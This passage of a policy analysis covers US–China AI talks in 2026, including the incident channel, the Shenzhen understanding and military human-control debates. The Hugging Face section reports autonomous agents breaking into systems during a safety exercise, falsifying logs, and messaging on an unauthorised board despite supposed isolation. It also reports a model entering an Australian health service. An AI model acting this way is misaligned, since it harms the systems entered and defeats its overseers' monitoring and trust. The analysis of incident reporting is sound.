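This method is more systematic than comparing two readouts, but it can't show what institutions would concede in negotiations because it only measures what they write about. An American company may take "transparency" to mean publishing test results, while a Chinese company may take it to mean registering an algorithm with the internet regulator. Domestic policy documents also tend to leave out military systems. The Geneva delegations could have agreed that AI should be reliable and still argued about chips.

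In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Ben Bucknall and colleagues, including Siddiqui, considered whether joint research would make dangerous systems more capable, reveal secrets or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They judged research on verification and on shared safety procedures suitable for cooperation. Such work would also help with checking the Lima promise, which is now impossible, but before Geneva the American official had said that the talks were not about "any form of technical collaboration".

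## The US–China dialogue and incident channel of 2026

For more than two years after the Geneva meeting, American and Chinese officials held no second round of talks on AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took up the subject at three meetings in 2026. In Beijing in May they agreed to hold talks, and in Washington in September they announced a regular dialogue and an incident channel. In Shenzhen in November, according to Trump, they agreed on "joint guardrails". Much of this was stated only in interviews and press conferences, and the written part is short.

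### A "protocol" in Beijing

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May. After the first day of talks, Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC that "the two AI superpowers are going to start talking". He said they would set up a "protocol" on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026).

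Bessent seems to have used "protocol" much more loosely than diplomats often do, perhaps to mean a shared list of precautions against terrorists and criminals. In diplomacy the word often means a binding addition to a treaty, like the one that gave nuclear inspectors wider access. Trump was vaguer than Bessent when he said on the flight home that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails".

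The White House's 17 May fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), does not mention AI. It covers Iran, North Korea, rare earths, 200 Boeing aircraft and poultry imports, and announces a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment.

The clearest official confirmation came from Beijing on 19 May, when Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun, answering a question at a daily briefing, said the presidents had agreed to hold a government-to-government dialogue on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he spoke about development, governance and "the progress of human civilization", but does not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

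The omission from the fact sheet probably doesn't indicate disagreement. Its title refers to results for American workers, farmers and industry, and a plan to talk about AI safety has no obvious benefit for any of them. But the omission left Bessent's protocol without an official text from either side to support it.

Bessent argued that the United States could discuss AI with China because "we are in the lead", and that this lead was also why China was interested. Fudan University's analysis points out that his focus on non-state actors moved the conversation away from military competition and towards a threat that both governments could share. He also wanted to put American best practices and values into AI models and "roll those out to the world", a goal China could hardly accept for a joint project.

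His description left out an important danger, which is that an AI agent could escape from a well-run American laboratory. A protocol against non-state actors would not necessarily cover such an escape, because criminals would not have obtained the model.

### How Mythos changed the conversation

The American company Anthropic had released its model Mythos only to selected users because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society, writing in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, thought that Mythos had partly driven the momentum for talks before the summit and had turned a polite discussion of AI governance into a harder one about cyberattacks.

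Lee wrote that Chinese officials were sceptical at first and treated the model's reputation as American hype or an excuse to deny China access. They then began to see that American companies could build powerful hacking tools and keep them from Chinese users, while China's telephone networks, infrastructure and logistics systems remained exposed to those tools. Without access to such a model, Chinese engineers could not use it to find and repair the same weaknesses first.

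In Washington, Bessent told Fox Business that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". He almost certainly meant Mythos. He expected another large jump from Google and OpenAI. American officials therefore had to worry about who might get hold of several such systems, and some of the most likely thieves were in China.

The evidence that Mythos caused the talks is suggestive but thin. Lee hedged her claim, and no official from either government has said that the model changed a decision. China had listed AI as a field for cooperation in Busan six months earlier, and the two countries' trade teams had been discussing it before Trump's visit. Mythos probably gave the governments a specific problem to discuss rather than the idea of holding talks. Chinese officials could not dismiss software that might break into a Chinese telephone exchange as theoretical,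 which, according to the Americans, is how they had dismissed runaway AI in Geneva.

The same fear encouraged less cooperative responses. By July the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to switch off worldwide access to Mythos 5 (a later version) and another model after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, had suggested in DigiChina's forum that Washington consider bringing China under a "protective umbrella" so that China could use such models for defence. That looks unlikely while Washington is trying to keep China from getting the models. Lee expected Beijing to tighten its rules on AI agents but still hurry to deploy them, because it saw them as a chance to overtake the United States.

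### September, and which talks came first

In July, Reuters reported that the two governments planned to discuss AI before Xi's visit to Washington in late September and that Bessent would lead the US side. Triolo told Reuters that the officials were unlikely to solve any major problem but might agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

The two sides met in New York on Sunday 20 September. He Lifeng, the vice-premier responsible for trade talks, led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent led the US delegation with the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes a meeting about trade and ends with a single sentence on AI. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) reports that Bessent called the meeting "very successful". Neither side announced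 a definition of a frontier model.

On 24 September a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI. Some later reports called the November talks the first instead, and on 11 November Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) presented the dialogue as new. The two governments had first met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

The commerce ministry's full sentence clears up most of the confusion about whether this was the first dialogue. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the spokesperson as saying that the first dialogue took place "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", whose eighth round had just ended. The Chinese business outlet Yicai printed the claim twice, once without those words, and a reader who saw only the shorter version would think the earlier Geneva talks had never happened.

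Geneva was therefore the first meeting between the two governments on AI. New York was the first under Trump's second administration and the first within the trade talks. The November meeting could count only as the first since the presidents named the dialogue. Both governments called it the "next" exchange, which implies that they counted New York as an earlier one.

### Two texts from Washington

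Trump and Xi then held a three-day summit in Washington, and the two governments announced the results in separate documents. The American one is the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry's version and notes that the White House described the outcomes in similar terms.

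| Subject | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-US AI Dialogue" |
| Subject of the talks | Risks and benefits | "Risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Incident channel | Yes | "A bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | By November | In November |
| Agreement on Trump's term | Yes | No |
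| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Office responsible | None | None |

The American deadline of November comes from *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), and *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) gives the same deadline. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese, though nobody seems to have tried to hold one.

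The different names matter less than they seem to. The governments disagreed about whether Xi had accepted Trump's vocabulary, but both confirmed the same dialogue, the same kind of channel and almost the same date. Their accounts match much more closely than the two Geneva readouts did. The arrangement still falls short of the US–Soviet hotline memorandum, because there is no document that both governments signed.

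At the summit, the two governments also promised to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported. They listed this separately from the AI channel, so the AI channel is apparently not meant for generals. Having two channels could cause trouble if officials did not know at first whether a break-in was an accident or an attack, since they might not know which one to use.

Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. An incident channel is a confidence-building measure, so it did not require him to add any.

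### What happened in November

Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner of the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Treasury released the text, and Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) quotes it at length. Bessent presented the dialogue, along with the Board of Trade and the Board of Investment, as part of a relationship that now depended on meetings between the two presidents.

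He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected officials to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also warned his audience to "harbor no illusions" about the differences between the two countries.

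His speech was more specific than the September texts, but he spoke for only one side. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list model testing or human judgment as subjects. Chinese officials could therefore arrive with a different agenda without breaking any published promise.

Trump and Xi met at a state guesthouse in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent and the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, sat beside Trump. According to the Chinese readout, the two sides promised more cooperation on AI and drug control, and an action plan for the overall relationship. The United States had not published an account by the next day, according to *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* in The Straits Times. Global Times' account of the afternoon includes Xi's remarks on AI but does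 not mention a separate session on it.

The Americans gave their account orally after flying home. On 20 November Trump told reporters at the White House that super intelligence "may be too super", and that he and Xi were "going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report from the American public broadcaster NPR, noted that nobody had said what the guardrails would be, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply. The same day, Bessent claimed that the presidents had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions.

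Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports Trump's promise as a statement that the two countries "could work together" on safeguards, which is weaker than an agreement to do so.

The exchange that the governments had promised for November was evidently separate from the meeting in Shenzhen. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported after the summit that the two sides had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for the 27th, and that their teams had been using the trade talks to work out the agenda and participants. That report is the only source for the date. It is unclear whether officials met that day or who would have attended, although He and Bessent led the September round. The newspaper also wrote that the two sides had agreed only to meet before the end of the year, so a missed November date might not mean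 that the dialogue had stopped.

There is no public sign that the incident channel works yet. On 10 November, Bessent spoke of a channel the countries were still setting up. A week later, according to EconoTimes, no public document specified who would staff it, what they would report or what the other side should do with a report. The governments may have settled some of this in private. But a channel that companies and junior officials have never heard of would be slow to use in an emergency.

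Trump and Xi expect to meet for the fourth time in 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Neither government has published plans for AI at that meeting, and Trump gave no date for his joint guardrails.

### How an incident channel would work

The United States and China need something closer to the US–Soviet agreement of September 1971 than to the 1963 hotline, which is the usual precedent. The hotline gave Washington and Moscow a way to talk. In 1971 they also promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of nuclear war. The US–China texts of September 2026 include a promise to set up a channel, but no duty to report incidents through it.

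Governments can only report incidents they know about, and Triolo told VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules requiring their major AI companies to report serious ones. California already requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to a state emergency office, normally within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Fifteen days is too long for an international warning, and the state office does not conduct foreign policy. Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours. Under that rule, the victim of a break-in is more likely to file a report than a laboratory whose agent has broken into someone else's computers.

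The governments would then have to agree on a threshold. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted by The Straits Times, asked whether an incident would include a stolen model, a break-in using AI or a market crash. Three specialists who spoke to VOA suggested different answers:

- Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country.
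- Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.
- Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separated accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks using AI, and wanted anything affecting nuclear command to reach both leaders quickly.

Triolo's trigger would catch far more incidents than Chan's. It might produce so many notices that nobody would read them carefully, and each one would reveal a failure by an American or Chinese company. But the damage an incident causes is a poor guide to how badly the other side might misunderstand it. An agent that enters a military supplier's network and copies nothing has done no economic harm, but it looks like espionage. If the purpose is to stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack, the threshold should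 depend partly on whose computers the agent has entered.

Triolo expected that answering the channel would also require dedicated technical staff, either at existing AI safety institutions or at new regulators. They would have to be available at night, because Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, and be able to reach senior officials quickly in the rare case that could not wait.

Suppose an American company's AI agent breaks into the scheduling system of a Chinese port. A useful notice would give the time of the break-in, the addresses it came from, the systems affected, whether the agent was still running and what the company had done to stop it. Chinese engineers could check most of these facts against their own records. It would also include a statement that the American government had not ordered the operation, which the engineers could not check. That statement would be easier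 to believe if the other details were accurate, though a government carrying out a real attack could send an equally accurate notice to disguise the attack.

Secrecy limits how much the notice could contain. The port's engineers would most want to know how the agent got in, so that they could close the gap, but American officials would least want to share that detail, because the same method might work against other targets, including American ones. Triolo thought that a channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that how long it lasted would depend on how it protected sensitive information. Chan suggested starting with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive. The governments might also promise not to use a notice as grounds for sanctions, since companies would otherwise have a strong reason to report as little as possible.

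How a country responds to a notice matters as much as the notice itself. Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the two countries lack shared criteria for giving notice and a common understanding of how to respond, according to EconoTimes. At a minimum, the receiving office could confirm that the message had arrived, describe what it was seeing and ask questions. It could also agree to wait a fixed time before publicly blaming anyone. Washington and Beijing have had trouble even making contact. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to take a call from his American counterpart.

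### The Hugging Face attack as a test

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best available case for testing these ideas. According to the Reuters report cited by VOA, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide their actions. METR, an American organisation that tests frontier models, found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had believed they were isolated from one another.

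OpenAI's August 2026 technical report and the press coverage of it give the main dates, which show that a government could have passed on little information at first.

| Date in 2026 | Event | What a government could have known |
|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face | Probably nothing |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | That an attack had happened, but not who was responsible |
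| 20 July | OpenAI concludes that its own agents were probably responsible | The source, if OpenAI told the government |
| 26 August | OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research publish reports | How the agents had behaved, in detail |

OpenAI discovered the attack nine days after it began. If the target had been a Chinese company, Beijing would have spent those days looking at a large, coordinated break-in by software from an American laboratory. The American government could truthfully have denied knowing about it, but Beijing would have had no particular reason to believe the denial.

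To be useful during those nine days, a channel would have had to let governments ask questions as well as admit responsibility. China could have described the intrusion and asked whether any American company recognised it. American officials could then have asked the few laboratories able to run so many agents, and OpenAI might have found the cause sooner if asked to look.

Even then, the answer might have been wrong, because OpenAI's agents had tampered with the records investigators would normally rely on. An honest company could have mistakenly told its government that its systems were not involved. A sensible procedure would allow for corrections and not treat a mistaken first notice as proof of bad faith.

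The US and China did not agree on the channel until September, and its published terms do not define an incident, so it is unclear whether the attack would have required a notice to Beijing. Hugging Face is an American company, so the attack would seem to be a domestic matter. Triolo's trigger would still cover the attack, because it includes unauthorised access in either country. Chan's probably would not, since nobody reported a hospital closure or anything comparable.

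China also had an interest that a purely geographical rule would miss, because the computers were not in China. Chinese companies publish many of their open models on Hugging Face, and developers around the world download them from there. If the agents had altered a Chinese model, the damage could have spread to everyone who used it, so Beijing would have had good reason to want a warning on 20 July.

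In an earlier incident that did cross a border, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service in June, during an internal training and evaluation exercise. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records, according to EconoTimes. If the service had belonged to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's rule would have required a notice and Chan's might not have, even though a foreign program inside a government health system is the sort of thing intelligence agencies take for espionage. A channel between Washington and Beijing would not have alerted Australia.

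### Why the Treasury leads

Treasury Secretary Bessent is an odd choice to lead talks about AI escaping human control. Security officials and diplomats led the Geneva delegations in 2024, but he and a Chinese vice-premier for trade lead the 2026 talks.

Part of the explanation is personal. David Sacks, the White House official in charge of AI policy, moved to an advisory role in March 2026, according to Fudan University's analysis. Bessent already led the economic talks and had Trump's confidence. He is now the lead American official on relations with China, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The Treasury also has an interest in the subject because banks are an obvious target for criminals with a powerful hacking model.

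The arrangement has practical advantages. The trade teams meet often, each has access to its president, and they have kept talking through disputes that might have ended other contacts. A dialogue attached to them is less likely to lapse through neglect, as the Geneva talks did. Beijing can also raise American chip restrictions there without being told that they belong in another meeting.

This is also the main weakness of the arrangement. When the same people negotiate about soybeans, tariffs, chips and AI accidents on the same day, they can trade one for another. Either side could postpone a session on AI to show displeasure about something else. The trade truce comes up for renewal on 10 January 2027, and the new Congress may push for stricter chip controls, according to The Straits Times. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States issued a chip rule that the Treasury had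 helped write, so Bessent was negotiating about shared risks just after his department had helped reduce China's access to computing power.

Expertise is also a problem. Published accounts of the New York meeting name economic officials but no AI specialists. Rush Doshi's complaint about the Chinese delegation in Geneva now seems to apply to Washington too. Trade officials can agree that a channel should exist, but someone who understands AI agents will have to write the threshold.

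Notices about break-ins should not have to wait for the next round of tariff talks. The governments could make such delays less likely by moving the incident channel to a permanent technical office and leaving the wider dialogue with Bessent and He.

### What each side can be held to

The five questions give the clearest results when applied separately to the four things that officials have announced.

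| Question | Bessent's "protocol" | Dialogue | Incident channel | Trump's "joint guardrails" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did both sides publish a text? | No | Yes, separately | Yes, separately | No |
| Does it require anything specific? | No | Another exchange | Setting up a line | No |
| Does it name an office or a date? | No | A month, but no office | Neither | Neither |
| Can anyone check? | There is nothing to check | Yes, if officials announce their meetings | Only whether the line exists | There is nothing to check |
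| What happened afterwards? | No text followed | One report of a session planned for 27 November | No sign that it operates | No details followed |

The dialogue is the easiest commitment to check, as the Woodside promise to hold talks was. The incident channel could be more valuable, but it is harder to judge. Each government could test the line by sending a message, but it could not know about accidents that the other had decided not to report.

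### A limit or a beginning?

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US–China relations allow. He argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits. He still thinks the dialogue could help each government understand the risks and serve as a confidence-building measure, VOA reports.

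Sisson expected no breakthrough in November either, but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University wanted the governments to start by comparing how they see the risks and what each can do about them at home, which he called "the low-hanging fruit". Chan thought an AI arms control treaty was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", but believed that Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve talks.

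These views are largely compatible. McGuire mainly describes what the two countries won't give up, while the others describe work that requires them to give up very little. A definition of an incident, a telephone number and a standard form for notices would not slow down any laboratory. McGuire's argument therefore explains the lack of a treaty much better than the lack of a telephone number.

The evidence since September still supports the pessimists. Two months after announcing the channel, the governments had published nothing more about how it would work, although the presidents had met again and Bessent had given a speech about the channel. Trump's joint guardrails would go further than McGuire expects if they limited what companies could do, but so far Trump has only mentioned them at a press conference.

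Two months is a short time to reach this kind of agreement, however. The Soviet Union and the United States signed their hotline agreement eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, even though they had just come close to nuclear war. At the same pace, an agreement after the attack on Hugging Face would come in March 2027.

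## Human control of weapons and military decisions

The US–China dialogue and incident channel deal mainly with accidents and criminals. On 20 November 2026, the day after Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had also reached an understanding on military use of AI. He considered this one of the major achievements of Trump's trip to Asia, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report.

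### What the two presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Bessent described the understanding in three quite different ways during one interview. His widest version was that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which would cover a drone's choice of target and perhaps the route of a supply convoy. He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", which would allow it to act alone in minor ones. Finally, he said that nobody should launch a major operation "without a human being involved", which would allow drones to pick their own targets once a general had ordered an offensive.

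The governments have not explained which operations count as major, how much a person must do, or how anyone would monitor compliance, as TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out.

The Chinese readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI. It presents the need to keep AI under human control as Xi's own view. It also says that the two sides "agreed" to draw up an action plan for their relationship, so Xinhua did report agreements when it thought the two sides had reached them.

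VOA found no written American statement that mentions the understanding. *Bessent*, an Epoch Times article (Frudd, 2026), reports that the White House did not answer a request for more detail before publication. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", which is not obviously about weapons.

The presidents also had little time. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes an hour-long meeting, which also had to cover trade and Taiwan. Xi may only have repeated his usual phrase about human control, which Bessent then applied to the armed forces. Or the presidents may have discussed weapons and Chinese officials left this out, as they briefly did with part of the Lima discussion in 2024. Either way, Beijing has not publicly promised what Bessent described.

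| | Lima, November 2024 | Shenzhen, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The decision to use nuclear weapons | "Any military decisions", or only "major" ones |
| Evidence | Nearly identical sentences in both readouts | One American official's interview |
| Chinese confirmation | Yes | Only of human control of AI in general |
| Office or date for follow-up | None | None |

Bessent's version is much broader than the Lima statement, since it would cover ordinary missiles and drones. But the statement is the stronger commitment, because both governments published it and it concerns one clearly identifiable decision.

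### What "human control" can mean

Military writers usually distinguish three arrangements by what a person does after switching the weapon on.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each strike | The person may approve whatever the computer suggests |
| Human on the loop | Watches, and can stop the system | There may be too little time to stop it |
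| Human out of the loop | Sets the target type, area and time beforehand | Civilians may enter the area after launch |

The last arrangement has existed since at least the 1990s. Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from that decade, circles over an area and dives on enemy radars when they switch on. China bought some of these drones. The Harpy is under human control only if the decision to launch it counts as control.

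The main American policy is a Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapons, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive does not ban such weapons, but designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review many of them before development and again before use. American officials have long preferred the word "judgment" to "control", because a commander can use judgment in deciding where and when to launch a weapon without controlling it afterwards.

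This policy may soon change. In June 2026 Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days, but it had not published a new version by late September, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (2026). On 30 September, Pete Hegseth, whose title is now secretary of war, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reports. Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, introduced two bills in June to preserve human accountability and soldiers' own skills, but Congress has not passed them.

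China uses the word "control" more freely. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, it divided them into acceptable and unacceptable weapons. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous as long as it stays under human control, which includes a person's ability to suspend it at any time. An unacceptable weapon has all five of these features: it is lethal, operates without human control throughout its task, cannot be stopped, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

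China's definition of an unacceptable weapon would prohibit almost nothing. A weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable, and few generals would want a weapon that nobody could stop and that might attack their own troops. China can therefore support a ban on "unacceptable" weapons and still develop most of the autonomous weapons its armed forces are likely to want.

### The example of missile defence

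If a low-flying missile travelling at one kilometre a second comes over the horizon 30 kilometres from a warship, the crew has about 30 seconds to respond. If ten missiles arrive together, a person who must approve each shot has about three seconds per missile, so navies let computers make these decisions. The American Phalanx gun can detect, track and fire at missiles by itself once the crew puts it in automatic mode, and Chinese warships carry similar guns. The American directive exempts many such defensive systems from senior review if an operator supervises them.

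Suppose the United States and China both promise to keep such systems under human control. One navy lets its software shoot only at incoming missiles. The other also lets its software fire back at the ship that launched them, while an officer watches, ready to switch it off. Both navies can claim that a person is in control and that they are only defending themselves. But the second navy's software could sink a ship with hundreds of sailors aboard before the officer understood what was happening. It is unclear whether Bessent's rule about "major" actions would forbid this, because nobody has said whether returning fire is a major action.

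Human supervision did not prevent mistakes with an earlier missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. An official American review found that the Patriot operated largely automatically and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software. The operators were formally in control but had little time and no good way to check the computer's output.

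The same difficulty arises with software that recommends targets. The American armed forces used a chatbot from Anthropic to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, or about one every 86 seconds, according to a Washington Post report relayed by UNIAN, a Ukrainian news agency. A large staff could still have examined each target properly, but a rule requiring only "involvement" would not make them do so. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American research institute, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. He also said that China's armed forces want AI to help them decide faster than their enemies.

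### The summits on military AI

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park left out military uses. The Netherlands and South Korea started a separate summit series, REAIM, on responsible AI in the military domain. The United States promoted its own text, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. All these documents are political commitments, and Russia has endorsed none of them.

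| Text | Endorsed by | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | 58 countries by the end of 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |

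The Call to Action was the vaguest of the four. It stressed that people remain responsible for decisions made with military AI and invited governments to write national policies. China could accept both points without changing anything.

Governments that endorse the Political Declaration say they will review new military AI systems for compliance with the laws of war, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, test systems throughout development and use, and keep the ability to switch off any that act in unintended ways. The Pentagon already required most of this of itself. An early version, from February 2023, also asked governments to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped that passage before other countries signed up. The declaration does not ban any weapons, and each government judges its own compliance.

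Support then fell sharply. The Seoul text restored the passage on nuclear weapons, and China did not endorse it. In A Coruña, Spain, the United States also refused to sign, although the 20 principles proposed there were no more binding than those it had endorsed in Seoul. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, compared the governments' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side would be better off if both held back but fears being the only one to do so. The comparison explains reluctance to accept limits better than it explains the American refusal to sign a voluntary text, which probably had more to do with the change of administration.

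### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The only negotiation that might produce a treaty is under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as booby traps and incendiary bombs. It has 128 parties, including the United States, China and Russia. A separate protocol covers each type of weapon and binds the countries that accept it.

The CCW's parties work by consensus, so a proposal fails if any one of them objects. The advantage is that the strongest military powers keep taking part. In 1995 they agreed to ban lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them in war, and the United States, China and Russia all later accepted the ban. But the ban covered only one unpopular weapon that armed forces could easily do without.

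Experts first met to discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and in 2016 the parties created a group of government experts open to all of them, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. At the 2021 review conference, supporters of a treaty failed to win agreement to negotiate one, and the parties sent the subject back to the experts. Stern's *Internationale Gemeinschaft scheitert mit Ächtung sogenannter Killer-Roboter* reported that the American delegation wanted a non-binding text, while Russia did not want to commit itself in advance.

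The experts then had until the end of 2026 to write a set of "elements" for an agreement, without deciding whether it would be binding. One draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combined "judgement", the American term, with "control", the term many other countries preferred. According to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, some delegates complained early in 2026 that language on predictable and reliable weapons had been dropped.

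American and Russian diplomats cut the text heavily behind closed doors on the final day of the experts' last session, in September. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) relays the Washington Post's finding that they forced out requirements for people to review targets chosen by AI, for weapons to work predictably and reliably, and for ethics to be considered. Each delegation brought about ten lawyers, nearly twice as many people as most others had, and smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes, 凤凰网 reports. The group still adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript, so supporters of stronger rules accepted the weakened text rather than lose it.

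Eleven weeks later, Bessent announced that humans should be involved in "any" military decision AI makes. Requiring humans to review AI-selected targets would have been one obvious way to do this. If American officials say they object to UN rules rather than to human review, the new Pentagon directive should keep the human judgment that the old one required.

### What the November conference decided

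The CCW's five-yearly review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, had counted over 70 countries ready to negotiate, including 66 parties to the convention, just over half of its members. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, formally proposed starting negotiations.

The United States proposed non-binding guidelines that would take five years to write, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day because it wanted observers, such as campaign groups, to speak only at the end. No other country supported this demand, but the session had to adjourn. The conference lost several formal meetings to the dispute, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

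*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) follows the wording through the final days. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account is detailed and fits the news reports.

| Time | Proposed task |
|---|---|
| Start of the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", mostly setting out existing law |
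| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia's delegates reportedly objected to the terms "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and said Moscow had not authorised them to accept negotiations of any kind. Both terms were removed from the text.

The conference therefore gave the expert group two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. It did not start treaty negotiations, ban any weapon or require human control. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the decision a "significant achievement" and said the possibility of a binding agreement was "still open", according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree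 to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that Max Tegmark, co-founder of the campaign group Future of Life Institute, complained that governments had agreed to "just talk about the issue, for the 14th year".

Nakamitsu is right that the new task goes slightly further than the old one, since the experts will now write an agreement and not just its elements. Løvold's claim that the United States and Russia got what they wanted is a little too strong, because the United States had asked for five years and only for guidelines. But either country can still block the result in 2028, and the decision doesn't make that less likely.

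Løvold blames both the United States and Russia in his headline, but the explicit refusals in his account of the last hours come from Russia. The United States may have been content to let Russia object. The News International also lists Israel, but not China, among the opponents of binding rules. China rarely needs to object because Russia and the United States object first.

### The votes in New York

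The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so no country can block a resolution there, and the votes show where governments stand.

| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For | Abstained | Against |
| Autonomous weapons, November 2025 (First Committee) | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained | Against |
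| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Against | Abstained | Against |

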